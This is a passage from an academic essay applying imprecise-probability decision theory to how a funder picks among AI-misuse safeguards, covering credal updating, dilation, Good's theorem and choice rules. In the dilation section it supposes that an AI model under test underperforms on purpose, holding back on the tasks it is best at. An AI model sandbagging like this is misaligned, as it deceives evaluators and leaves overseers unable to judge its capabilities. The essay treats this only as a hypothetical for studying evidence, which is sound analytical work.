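Elga's argument is about one person whose opinion stays the same, but organisations can make the same mistake even when everyone in them has exact probabilities. Suppose the team responsible for classifiers thinks p is 0.35, while the team responsible for weight security thinks it is 0.65. Each team expects to lose half a unit by buying its safeguard, so both refuse and the organisation forgoes a sure 2 units. Exact probabilities would prevent this only if the teams shared them, so Elga's conclusion does little to help here.

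Gamma-maximin does not help if each team counts only its own safeguard, because it then requires both teams to refuse. Even if both teams maximise the lower expectation of the organisation's total, each has to guess what the other will do. Suppose they decide at the same time, and the classifier team thinks the other will buy with probability r. Buying classifiers then has a lower expectation of 3r – 1 and refusing has one of –r, so the team buys if r is above one quarter. If each team expects the other to refuse, neither buys. Looking ahead helped the single funder only because the second decision-maker knew about the first purchase and took it into account.

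A portfolio review, in which one body compares combinations of safeguards, removes the problem when all the offers are available at once, because the body can choose directly between "both" and "neither". Chandler explains that someone who decides step by step never gets that choice, so "both" being better than "neither" does not settle the matter for her.

However, the review has to bind the teams. Maximality permits it to choose weight security alone, but if the team responsible may reconsider before buying, maximality also permits that team to refuse, and the organisation could again end up buying neither. Elga's objection to plans is weaker here than for a person acting alone, because breaking the plan causes further problems once other teams have set their budgets expecting weight security.

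The reviewers also need to know how the safeguards work together. If classifiers and weight security together avert v units less than the sum of their separate effects, buying both yields a net gain of 2 − v, so the certain gain disappears once v reaches 2. Teams working separately may never have had a reason to estimate v.

Comparing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten proposals allow 1,024 combinations and 40 allow about 1.1 trillion. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, therefore work backwards from the last decision instead of listing every plan. They note that Gamma-maximin can give different answers under the two methods. In an example adapted from Seidenfeld, it accepts a plan at the outset but rejects the later steps that would amount to the same plan. An organisation could catch cases like the funder's with a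 simpler check, by keeping a list of refused proposals and testing whether any two together have a positive lower expectation. With 40 refused proposals, this means checking 780 pairs. The check could miss gains that require three or more safeguards.

Budget rounds add a further difficulty, because this year's reviewers may not know what will be proposed next year. A funder who refused classifiers before anyone had proposed weight security did not knowingly pass up a certain gain. If the classifier offer is still open when weight security is proposed, she can consider the two together and still secure the gain. She loses it only if the offer has expired or the price has risen too far, so she has some reason to pay for an option to buy classifiers later.

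Evidence may also arrive between rounds, which Elga's case excludes. If it narrows the range for p to between 0.6 and 0.7, weight security would net between –1 and 0, and the funder is right to refuse it. But she would be wrong to let last year's refusal of classifiers stand, because they now net between 2 and 3.

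## Can more testing leave two safeguards as hard to compare as before?

A funder who learns something new has to update her credal set. The standard method is to update each member separately. A member that gave the evidence E the probability p(E) changes its probability for any event X to

p(X given E) = p(X and E) / p(E).

The revised members form the new set, and members that gave the evidence a probability of zero drop out.

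Suppose investigators find signs of a coming attack, and these signs are twice as likely if the attack will use the hosted service as if it will use copied weights. This evidence doubles the odds of the service route under each member of the set, so the range for p moves from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.46–0.82. The new range still includes 0.5, so classifiers and weight security are still incomparable.

### Learning from past attempts

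A record of past attempts can narrow the range much further. In Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, each member of the set starts as if it had already seen s attempts. The members disagree about how many of these imaginary attempts came through the service, from none of them to all of them. If k of n real attempts came through the service, the probability that the next one will lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

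The width of the range is s/(n + s), which shrinks as the record grows. Common choices for s are 1 and 2. With s = 2, two invented records give these results:

| Service attempts | Range for p | Classifiers minus weight security |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 2 to 6 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.49 to 0.51 | –0.2 to 0.2 |

Given the short record, classifiers are better on every plausible distribution, while given the long one, the two safeguards are incomparable. But the funder with the long record has still learned a lot. Choosing the wrong one of the two would now add at most about 0.2 units of expected harm, compared with 4 units when p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. She can also rule out supplier screening, because it averts 4.5 units and each of the others now averts at least 4.9.

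The short record is weaker evidence than its range suggests. If both routes were equally common in the long run, about one set of 8 attempts in seven would still have 6 or more through the service. A 95 percent confidence interval for 6 in 8 runs from about 0.35 to 0.97. Walley's range instead measures how much the estimate depends on the opinion one started with. With s = 2, classifiers become better on every distribution as soon as service attempts outnumber the others by three, even if there have been only three attempts.

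A larger s widens the model's range of probabilities. With s = 4, the short record gives a range of 0.5 to 0.83, and classifiers are no longer better across the whole range. The record does not determine s. The model also assumes that attempts come from a stable process, which fails if attackers change routes after the funder buys a safeguard.

### Sets that never learn

A funder who wants to assume nothing might start with every value of p from 0 to 1. Suppose a member gives the service route a probability of h, and the evidence has probability a on that route and b on the other. The member's new probability is

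ah / (ah + b(1 – h)).

The result is 0 when h is 0 and 1 when h is 1. The values in between still fill the whole interval, so the range remains 0 to 1 however strong the evidence is. This is called belief inertia, which Levi discussed in 1980.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this did not trouble Walley. He thought that a set representing complete ignorance would inevitably be of little practical use, but that a set close to it could lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, suppose the funder starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99 for the probability of the service route, which excludes only the most extreme values. The funder then receives two independent reports, each ten times as likely on the service route as otherwise. The lower limit rises to 0.09 after the first report and to just over 0.50 after the second, so classifiers are then better on every distribution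 in the set.

Trimming the ends of the range is not always enough, because the funder must exclude opinions that no evidence could change. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that a range of 0.1 to 0.9 is just as inert if the members at its ends are unaffected by evidence. By contrast, Walley's model allows almost any probability from 0 to 1 for the first attempt but still updates on the result, because each member's starting probability carries no more weight than s observed attempts.

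Another response is to change how the funder updates. Seamus Bradley has defended a rule called Alpha Cut, which discards any member that assigned the evidence a much lower probability than some other member. A funder who used it could start from complete ignorance and still learn. But Peden and colleagues show that the rule can change the range too much on little evidence. They set the cut-off at 75 percent of the highest probability that any member assigned the evidence. A single toss that lands heads then narrows the range for heads from 0.01–0.99 to 0.74–0.99. If the funder applied the same rule to attacks, one attempt through the service would be enough for her to rank classifiers first.

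The rule also gives ranges that contradict each other. After three heads and one tail, the lower probability is 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. Someone with those opinions would pay 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 on heads and 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 on tails, and would lose 0.2 whichever way the coin landed.

### The cost of learning slowly

A set that does learn may still learn slowly. In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), Mantas Radzvilas, William Peden and Francesco De Pretis measured how slow learning affected the winnings of simulated agents that bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, an agent saw four tosses and could then bet on a fifth. A price d, drawn at random between 0 and 1, set the stakes. A bet on heads won 1 – d or lost d, a bet on tails won d or lost 1 – d, and an agent that abstained got nothing. The agents remembered all earlier tosses.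 Each test lasted 1,000 games, and the chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

One agent, Stan, had a flat prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, its probability for heads was (k + 1)/(n + 2). The other agents used credal sets with nine different decision rules. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis report in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* that none of these agents earned more than Stan on average at any bias, and that all of them earned less when the coin strongly favoured one side. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, which is more surprising because caution is one of the usual reasons for using a credal set. The cautious agents abstained from profitable early bets and so had no winnings to cover their later losses.

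A follow-up study, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, gives more detail. The range for heads there ran from (k + 1)/(n + 100) to (k + 99)/(n + 100), so it started at 0.01 to 0.99. After 24 heads in 25 tosses it was still 0.2 to 0.984, while Stan's estimate was 0.93. The researchers ran 1,000 tests at each bias. When the chance of heads was 0.9, the agents made these choices in an average test:

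| Agent | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Gamma-maximin | 830 | 93 | 77 |
| Minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Hurwicz rule, weight of 1/4 on the worst case | 869 | 131 | 0 |

An agent that knew the bias would bet on heads whenever the price was below 0.9, or in about 900 games. The Hurwicz agent never abstained, but it bet on the wrong side more often than Stan. In an example from Peden and colleagues, 8 of the first 9 tosses land heads and the price is 0.7. Stan puts the chance of heads at 0.82 and bets on heads. The Hurwicz agent puts the chance between 0.08 and 0.98. A bet on tails would do very well if the chance were 0.08, and the agent's rule gives most of the weight to each bet's best case, so it bets on tails.

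We can use the formulas for the ranges to estimate how much the delay costs. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the chance of heads is 0.9, an agent that knew the bias would earn 0.41 per game on average. The Gamma-maximin agent gives up about 2 percent of this over 1,000 games. Over the first ten games, it gives up about 63 percent, while Stan gives up about 2 percent. The early games are the ones relevant to AI safeguards, because nobody has records of thousands of serious attacks.

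However, most of that early loss comes from the width of the starting set. Under Walley's model with s = 2, a Gamma-maximin agent would forgo only about 3 percent over the first ten games. The simulated agents learned slowly because the priors at the ends of their sets carried as much weight as 100 observed tosses. Peden and colleagues agree that a narrower set would improve the results, but object that it would represent the agent's ignorance less faithfully. A funder has to decide how much that matters to her. If she sees no reason for any opinion about attackers to be as firm as 100 observations would make it, she need not include such opinions in her set.

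Changing the update rule did not close the gap. Agents that used Dempster's rule to combine evidence had slightly narrower ranges (0.206 to 0.976 after 24 heads in 25 tosses), but earned about the same as agents that conditioned each member of the set. Alpha Cut agents that used the Hurwicz rule did no better than ordinary ones.

The task also suited Stan. The coin's bias never changed, the agents knew this, and every toss was informative. Radzvilas and colleagues accept that many other exact priors would have done worse than the credal sets. They also suggest that Stan would do badly if it could bet on the total number of heads in 5,000 tosses, but they mistakenly assume it would start out nearly certain that the total would be close to 2,500. Its flat prior makes every total from 0 to 5,000 equally likely. Tasks in which the process changes or the agents do not know its structure are better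 examples of ones that might favour credal sets. Attackers who adapt to new safeguards would present such a task. The researchers left these tasks for later work and do not think their results are a reason to abandon credal sets.

### When any result widens the range

New evidence can also widen a range, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation. White's example uses a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the statement is true paints over the coin's markings, then writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the statement facing up.

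Before you looked, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now you know that the coin has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. The probability of heads therefore equals the probability of the statement, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed facing up, the probability of heads would be 1 minus the probability of the statement, which could also be anything from 0 to 1.

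A test of an AI model could have the same structure. Suppose attackers will take whichever route the model helps them with more, and good records from similar models show that the chance of this route being the hosted service is exactly one half. Classifiers and weight security then avert 5 units each. A laboratory now scores the model on tasks from both kinds of attack. If the model tried its best, the higher score shows where it would help attackers more. If it underperformed on purpose, it held back most on the tasks it was best at, so the higher score points to the wrong route. The funder can say only that the probability that the model tried its best is between 0.3 and 0.9, and that this probability does not depend on which route the model helps with more.

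| Higher score | Range for p | Classifiers | Weight security | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Hosted-service tasks | 0.3 to 0.9 | 3 to 9 | 1 to 7 | 4.5 |
| Copied-weights tasks | 0.1 to 0.7 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 4.5 |

The two safeguards were equally good before the test but are incomparable after it, whichever score was higher. Repeating the test would not help if the model behaves the same way each time.

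The test has this effect only because the probability that the model tried could be above or below 0.5. If that probability were between 0.6 and 0.9, either result would settle the comparison. A higher score on the hosted-service tasks would put p between 0.6 and 0.9, and classifiers would be better on every distribution. A higher score on the other tasks would put p between 0.1 and 0.4, and weight security would be better. The funder should therefore look for evidence of whether the model tried before she pays for more scores.

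White thinks that dilation shows a fault in credal sets. He argues that if you know your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side of his coin you see, you should adopt that range now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two results lead to different sets of distributions, even though the range for heads is the same. A distribution that gives the statement a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads after one result and to 0.1 after the other. The two results are equally likely, so its average is still 1/2. Each distribution's present probability for heads equals the average of its future ones, as White's principle requires. Your original opinion was also not entirely exact, because the probability that the coin would land heads with the statement facing up already ranged from 0 to 1/2.

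In *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler answer White's complaint about irrelevant news by arguing that the news only seems irrelevant. Dilation requires the two events to depend on each other under at least some of the distributions in the set. With White's coin, the side you see is irrelevant to heads only under a distribution that gives the statement a probability of exactly one half. Under every other distribution, it is evidence for or against heads. These replies seem enough to defend the opinions themselves.

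### Paying not to know

Dilation is harder to defend when someone has to act on it. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if White's coin lands heads. Before a person looks at the coin, her expected gain from buying the ticket is 0.5 – 0.4 = 0.1. After either result, the lower expectation is –0.4. If she follows Gamma-maximin, which ranks options by lower expectation, she will then refuse the ticket. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 0.1 to decide without looking.

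The funder has the same problem with the test of the model. If the laboratory doesn't run it, she buys classifiers or weight security and averts 5 units of harm. If it does, she chooses screening under Gamma-maximin after either result, because the other two have lower expectations of 3 and 1. She would give up as much as half a unit of harm averted to prevent the test.

Someone with exact probabilities never has a reason to do this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of a decision for such a person. She can choose separately after each result, and she can always make the choice she would have made without the evidence. If result i has probability P(i), then

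sum over i of P(i) × (best expectation after result i) ≥ best expectation without the evidence.

*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) explains that Good's theorem applies, under some conditions, to people who learn something with certainty and update by conditioning on it. After Good's paper appeared, Levi and Seidenfeld sent him an example of dilation, and he mentioned the correspondence in a 1974 follow-up.

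Good's theorem applies to each member of a credal set separately. Under a member that gives the statement on the coin a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected gain from the ticket is 0.1, whether or not the bettor looks at the coin first. Under a member that gives the statement a probability of 0 or 1, the expected gain is 0.3 if the bettor can look first. So no member supports paying to avoid looking. Gamma-maximin conflicts with all of them because it uses a different member after each result. If the statement faces up, it uses the member that gives the statement a probability of 0, and if the denial faces up, it uses the member that gives the statement a probability of 1.

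Maximality meets the standard that Bradley and Steele set for such cases, because it does not require you to avoid looking at the coin. You may still buy the ticket after either result, though the rule also permits you to refuse it.

If the funder can bind herself to a plan before the test, even Gamma-maximin gives her no reason to avoid the test. She averts 5 units on every plausible distribution if she plans to buy classifiers whatever the result, and between 3 and 9 if she plans to buy the safeguard that matches the higher score. Gamma-maximin ranks the first plan higher, so she can let the laboratory run the test and ignore the result. But once she sees the result, applying the rule again will lead her to switch to screening, so she needs some way to hold herself to the plan.

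Grünwald and Halpern argue more generally, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, that people who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proves that people with coherent imprecise opinions still value evidence in another sense, because they defer, by a standard he calls S-Trust, to the opinions they would have after learning it. This makes their attitude to evidence look more reasonable, but a funder who uses Gamma-maximin may still pay to cancel a test.

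In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found that even people with single probabilities may pay to avoid information if those probabilities do not add up in the usual way over infinitely many possibilities. Good's guarantee can also fail when a person's decision to learn affects the thing she is learning about. For example, if attackers find out which routes a laboratory has tested and change their plans, a test could do harm even if the funder has an exact value for p.

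A funder who ignores a test result for now should still keep it. Suppose the model scored higher on the hosted-service tasks, and she later gets independent evidence that is four times as likely if the model tried as if it did not. The range for the probability that it tried moves from 0.3–0.9 to 0.63–0.97, and p has the same range. Classifiers now avert at least 6.3 units and weight security at most 3.7. Without the earlier test result, the new evidence would leave p at 0.5 and the two safeguards tied.

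## How can one choose among the safeguards that remain?

When p, the probability that the next serious attempt comes through the hosted service, can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, maximality rules out identity checks and leaves classifiers, weight security and supplier screening. E-admissibility also rules out supplier screening. Thinking harder about the same evidence will not shorten either list, so any method the funder uses to choose a single safeguard must add something the evidence does not contain, such as a value judgement, an assumption about costs or a coin toss.

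### Picking one, or applying a second criterion

The funder can simply pick any safeguard that maximality permits, which in the example means any of the three. Sen thought this reasonable. Picking adds no claim about attackers or values. But other people may read the purchase as a judgement that the chosen safeguard is better, so she should say that she picked it.

Picks can also be inconsistent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare. She weighs the competing considerations slightly differently each time, so she may choose x over y today and y over x next month. She looks unreliable to an observer who sees only her choices. Choices made by lottery also vary, but the source of the variation is at least explicit.

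Most people would rather have a reason for their choice, which they can get by applying a second criterion to the remaining options. Levi filters first by E-admissibility, then by security against bad results. The second criterion ties classifiers with weight security if the funder measures harm averted. It favours weight security if she instead measures the harm that remains and copied weights would do twice as much harm as misuse of the service. If she filters first by maximality instead of E-admissibility, screening also remains, and it has the highest lower expectation of harm averted.

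Price is a more common second criterion, but it must be applied only after comparing how much harm the safeguards avert. If identity checks were the cheapest of the four safeguards, a funder who started with price would buy them, even though screening averts more harm on both routes.

Even if she applies maximality before price, comparing safeguards in pairs can bring her back to where she started. Suppose that screening is unavailable, and that identity checks are cheapest, followed by weight security and then classifiers. She chooses weight security over classifiers because the two are incomparable and weight security is cheaper. She chooses classifiers over identity checks because classifiers avert more expected harm at every plausible p. She chooses identity checks over weight security because these two are also incomparable and identity checks are cheaper. If she started with classifiers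 and made these swaps one at a time, she would end up with classifiers again, having paid any switching costs. If she considers all three together, maximality removes identity checks and she selects weight security on price. She should therefore apply maximality to the whole list, then choose by price among the safeguards that remain.

### Splitting the money, or waiting

Splitting the money evenly between classifiers and weight security averts 5 units at every value of p, provided that dividing the money does not reduce its effect. The split is still incomparable with either safeguard on its own, since classifiers avert 2 units more than the split at p = 0.7 and 2 units fewer at p = 0.3. A funder who splits the money gives up the chance of doing better in exchange for a result that does not depend on p.

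She could also wait and try to learn more. If she knew the route of the next attempt in advance, she would buy the matching safeguard and avert 10 units. For someone who would otherwise buy classifiers, the expected gain is

10 – 10p = 10(1 – p),

which is between 3 and 7 units. She should therefore be willing to give up almost 3 units of harm averted for this information, whatever p is.

Waiting is risky because the attempt may come before the wait is over. Let t be the probability that it does, and suppose t is the same for both routes. If the funder has no safeguard in the meantime, waiting averts 10(1 – t) units in expectation. If t is below 0.3, this is more than either classifiers or weight security could avert on any plausible distribution. If t is between 0.3 and 0.7, waiting and buying are incomparable. A contract that let her buy one safeguard now and exchange it later would remove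 most of this difficulty.

No study will identify the route with certainty. If a study identifies the right route 80 percent of the time, whichever route is coming, acting on its result averts 8 units. Acting on the result beats both safeguards on every plausible distribution only if the study's accuracy is above 70 percent. She would learn less from most research, because it would concern the general chance of each route and not the next attacker's plans. Learning the exact value of p would gain her up to 4 units over buying classifiers, but nothing if p were 0.5 or more. Some tests, like the one a model may deliberately fail, would widen her range. So if waiting has any drawback, it is not clearly better than buying now.

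### Letting the stakes decide how wide a set to use

Hill's (2016) slides, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, give an example with the same structure as the choice between classifiers and weight security. A flood defence is worth 100 if floods come and nothing if droughts do, and the values are reversed for a drought defence. Hill asks whether you would rather choose between them in 2016 or in 1946. Hill's (2018) article with the same title explains the point of such comparisons. Climate change has made regional forecasts much less certain than statistics on a stable climate would be, yet orthodox theory requires the same decision whenever the best-guess probabilities are the same, however unsure the planner is about them.

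Hill proposes that a belief should affect a decision only if we hold it with enough confidence, and that higher stakes require more confidence. A single credal set cannot represent degrees of confidence, because each statement about probabilities either holds throughout the set or does not. Hill therefore uses several sets, each inside the next. We have more confidence in a statement if it holds throughout a larger set. For example, the smallest set might represent the views of a few leading scientists, the next those of all full professors, and the largest those of the whole scientific community.

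In *Climate Change Assessments*, Richard Bradley (not the Seamus Bradley cited earlier), Helgeson and Hill apply the model to policy. In their example about tomorrow's weather, the probability of rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest set, 0.3 to 0.7 in the next and 0.1 to 0.9 in a wider one. The decision-maker works out what is at stake, decides how much confidence that calls for, and takes the smallest set that provides it. She then applies an ordinary rule, such as Gamma-maximin, to that set.

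They also explain why one set of probabilities is not enough. Boarding a bus without a ticket and building a nuclear plant near a town can both involve a small, imprecise probability of a bad outcome. Suppose the plant's gains and losses are 100,000 times as large. Expected value and Gamma-maximin give the same answer in both cases, because multiplying every value by the same number does not change how the options rank. With nested sets, someone can be more cautious about the plant.

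Suppose the few analysts who have studied attackers most closely put p between 0.55 and 0.65, while the field as a whole allows 0.3 to 0.7.

| Set | Classifiers | Weight security | Screening | Verdict of maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes: 0.55 to 0.65 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 4.5 | classifiers |
| High stakes: 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 4.5 | none ruled out |

For a short trial of a weak model, the funder might think the narrow set is enough and buy classifiers. For a system that could help someone kill thousands of people, she would use the wide set, and the three safeguards would be incomparable again. If she then applied Gamma-maximin, she would buy screening, even though her opinion of attackers would be the same in both cases.

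She can use this method without the whole family of sets. Classifiers are better than weight security whenever p is above 0.5, and better than screening whenever p is above 0.45. So she can ask the analysts how confident they are that p is above 0.5, and then judge whether that confidence is high enough for her decision.

The method adds a value judgement about how cautious to be. Bradley and colleagues see this as an advantage, because scientists can report how confident they are while the public or its representatives decide how cautious to be. When Gamma-maximin is applied to a single set of probabilities, readers cannot tell how far the set reflects the evidence and how far it reflects the caution of whoever chose it.

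Climate scientists already report confidence separately from probability. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) reports that a recent assessment found with high confidence that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming, and with medium confidence that the warming would very likely be below 5°C. Bradley and colleagues recommend answering the same question at several confidence levels. In their made-up example, the chance of more than 6°C of warming is at most 0.1 with medium confidence and at most 0.2 with high confidence. An adviser on safeguards could do the same for p.

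*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not implement the proposal coherently, and that adopting it might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend the proposal against a comment that recommended against it. They had acknowledged in the earlier paper that one group's "high confidence" may not mean the same as another's, and that someone would have to develop a common scale.

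The larger problem is that decisions about AI safeguards usually have high stakes. The method settles small decisions, but it rules out the fewest options in large ones, where the funder most needs help. It also gives developers a reason to describe the stakes as low, particularly if they count only their own losses.

### Counting how much of the set favours an option

Under maximality, two options go unranked if even one distribution in the set reverses their order. The domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966, instead chooses the option that has the highest expected value on the largest share of the set. If equal intervals of p count equally, classifiers and weight security each have the highest expected value on half of the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the criterion does not choose between them.

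Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare this rule to an election in which each distribution counts as a vote for the option that is best under it. Similar options can split the vote. Suppose a second version of the classifiers averts 9.6 units on the service route and 0.6 on the other, which makes it better than the original when p is below 0.6. Weight security is now best on about 49 percent of the range, the new version on 26 percent and the original on 25 percent. Weight security wins, even though one of the two classifier versions is best on most of the range.

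Robust satisficing avoids this by counting each distribution in favour of every option that is good enough under it. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe a decision-maker who first asks what outcome would be good enough and then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Applied to a credal set, the rule scores each option by the share of the set's distributions under which its expected value reaches a target.

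| Target (units averted) | Classifiers | Weight security | Screening | Even split | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a target of 4, screening succeeds across the whole range, and classifiers succeed across three quarters of it. At a target of 5, only the even split succeeds across the whole range, and screening never succeeds. When several options tie for the top score, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that one can choose among them on other grounds, such as by ruling out dominated options. At a target of 4, that would favour the even split over screening if the funder can divide the money without loss.

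Scores under this rule depend mostly on the target, and small differences in effect near the target can change them too much. If splitting the budget loses 1 percent of the effect, the split averts 4.95 units instead of 5, and its score at a target of 5 falls from 100 percent to zero. The rule makes more sense when there is an independent reason to care about the target, for instance if hospitals could cope with the remaining harm once a safeguard had averted 5 units.

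Robust satisficing comes mainly from planners who use Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation. They simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. In a study from 2000 that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two, using 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The combined policy did better than taxes alone when serious climate damage and an economy that broke classical assumptions were both at least moderately likely. The planners then searched for futures in which their recommendation failed. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, which uses flood walls as its example, notes that a first round of analysis can also suggest policies that nobody had considered. The funder might discover the even split this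 way.

These planners often set the target in terms of regret, because they want to avoid choices that look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed target, because with a regret-based target, as with minimax regret, adding a new option can change the ranking of the old ones. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If every option led to the end of life on Earth, none would have any regret, but the outcome would still be catastrophic.

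The shares in the table also depend on the scale, as does the share of the range on which classifiers beat weight security. At a target of 4, classifiers and weight security each succeed on 75 percent of the range when it is measured in p, but when it is measured in the odds of the service route, classifiers succeed on 87.5 percent and weight security on 56 percent.

Mogensen and Thorstad take the objection further, observing that counting seems to put probabilities on the probabilities. That would bring the funder back to a single value, which is p = 0.5 if the weights are uniform. They suggest replying that weights are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. If the whole set is the right response to thin evidence, no member is the correct one, and the weights measure only how widely an option succeeds. But they are unsure how persuasive this is, and note that planners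 often describe the probabilities as "unknown", as though one of them were right. The reply is weak for a funder who thinks of p as the real rate at which attackers use the service. She can avoid the problem if some option reaches the target on every plausible distribution, as screening does for a target of 4, because that option succeeds on 100 percent of the set whichever scale is used to measure it.

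If she is willing to assign weights to the probabilities in the set, she could instead use a rule that takes account of how much each option averts. Bradley and colleagues describe one such rule, which Klibanoff and others published in 2005. It applies a function that penalises low values to each expectation, then averages the results. Suppose she gives p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 equal weight. If the function is the square root, classifiers are worth as much as a guaranteed 4.8 units, which is more than screening. If it is minus the reciprocal, which penalises low values more heavily, they are worth 4.2 units, which is less than screening. Bradley and colleagues object that such models need numerical weights, while experts usually say only that they are more or less confident.

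### Setting aside effects that nobody can compare

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose a different way to choose, by leaving out the people for whom nobody can tell which option is better. They illustrate it with invented figures for Mogensen's two charities. Bed nets are worth 10 to a child saved from malaria, and a granted wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future people get –100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The probability of running out is 0.3 after a donation to the wish charity, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after a donation for bed nets. The total expected value is then 6 for the wish charity and anywhere from –60 to 15 for the bed nets, so the two are incomparable. If the donor sets future people aside, the bed nets are better, because they are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

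The idea has two versions. In the bottom-up version, the donor sets aside each beneficiary for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the effects on the rest. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better.

Bracketing could restore some rankings that a funder had lost. Suppose that each safeguard has unknown effects on future people, large enough to cancel the advantage of classifiers over identity checks. If she leaves those people out, classifiers are better again. But bracketing does not help her choose between classifiers and weight security. If the two routes of attack would harm different people, classifiers are clearly better for those harmed by an attack through the service, and weight security is clearly better for the others. She then has nobody to set aside, and the conflict between the two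 groups remains. If both routes would harm the same people, the comparison is unclear for all of them, and setting them aside leaves nothing to compare.

The method adds the moral view that effects we cannot compare should not stop us from acting on those we can. This view is intuitively appealing, but Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that both versions of the method can rank options in a circle, as the price criterion did. They reply with a form of bracketing for sequences of choices that avoids giving up value for nothing. The bottom-up version also violates the principle that an option that turns out better in every state is better overall, so they prefer the top-down one. In a recent forum post responding to the paper, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) notes that DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, had earlier expressed both sympathy for the idea and doubts about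 it.

### Passing the decision on

The funder may also leave the choice among the three remaining safeguards to someone with the authority to make it, such as a minister or a board. Economists usually explain deferral by what the other person knows. Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, adds that people also defer because they are unsure, even when nobody else knows more. In his model, a person makes the decision herself if she is confident enough given its importance. If she is not, she defers when deferring has smaller disadvantages for her than deciding while unsure, and otherwise follows her best guess.

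The model helps to explain why people pay fund managers whose knowledge does not justify the fee, and Hill suggests it may also help to explain why they consult horoscopes. It is less convincing as a guide for a public funder. The burden of deciding in this model is psychological, and a funder's discomfort is a poor reason to delay protecting other people. If there is a 5 percent chance of an attempt while a board deliberates, and she would otherwise have bought classifiers, the delay reduces the expected harm averted by between 0.15 and 0.35 units.

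An analyst has a better reason to defer to someone else when the choice depends on a value judgement that is not hers to make. She can say that the evidence leaves three safeguards, but a minister who answers to voters has a better claim to decide how cautious the public should be. The minister's decision adds authority and accountability, but no evidence about p unless the minister has some.

If there is no time to defer, the funder can use only the beliefs she holds with enough confidence, a strategy for completing a partial ranking that Hill (2016) describes in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*. In the example, she could apply Gamma-maximin to the wide set and buy screening. Alternatively, she can follow her best guess. If her best guess is p = 0.6, she buys classifiers.

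Benavoli and colleagues study an AI assistant that can act at once, do nothing or defer to a human, and that learns what she wants from her past choices. If she looks unreliable because she had to rank options she cannot compare, an assistant that is certain about her preferences never finds it best to defer to her. They conclude that people who supply such data should be allowed to say that two options are incomparable. If the human can say so and is rational, deferring is never dominated, which roughly means that neither acting nor doing nothing is at least as good as deferring on all of her scales of value and better on some.

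This is weaker than proving that the assistant will defer. The assistant may choose an undominated option but does not have to, just as maximality permits the funder to choose a particular surviving safeguard without requiring it. The incomparability in the proof also comes from several scales of value rather than several probabilities, so the result does not carry over directly to credal sets.

### Keeping what is already in place

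Bewley's rule for incomplete preferences is to keep the status quo unless some alternative is better on every plausible distribution. Hill treats this as deferring to nature. A funder who already has weight security or classifiers keeps that safeguard. One who has identity checks replaces them, because classifiers and screening are both better at every plausible p. The rule adds a preference for existing arrangements, which can be reasonable if switching is expensive or if other people have made plans around the current safeguard.

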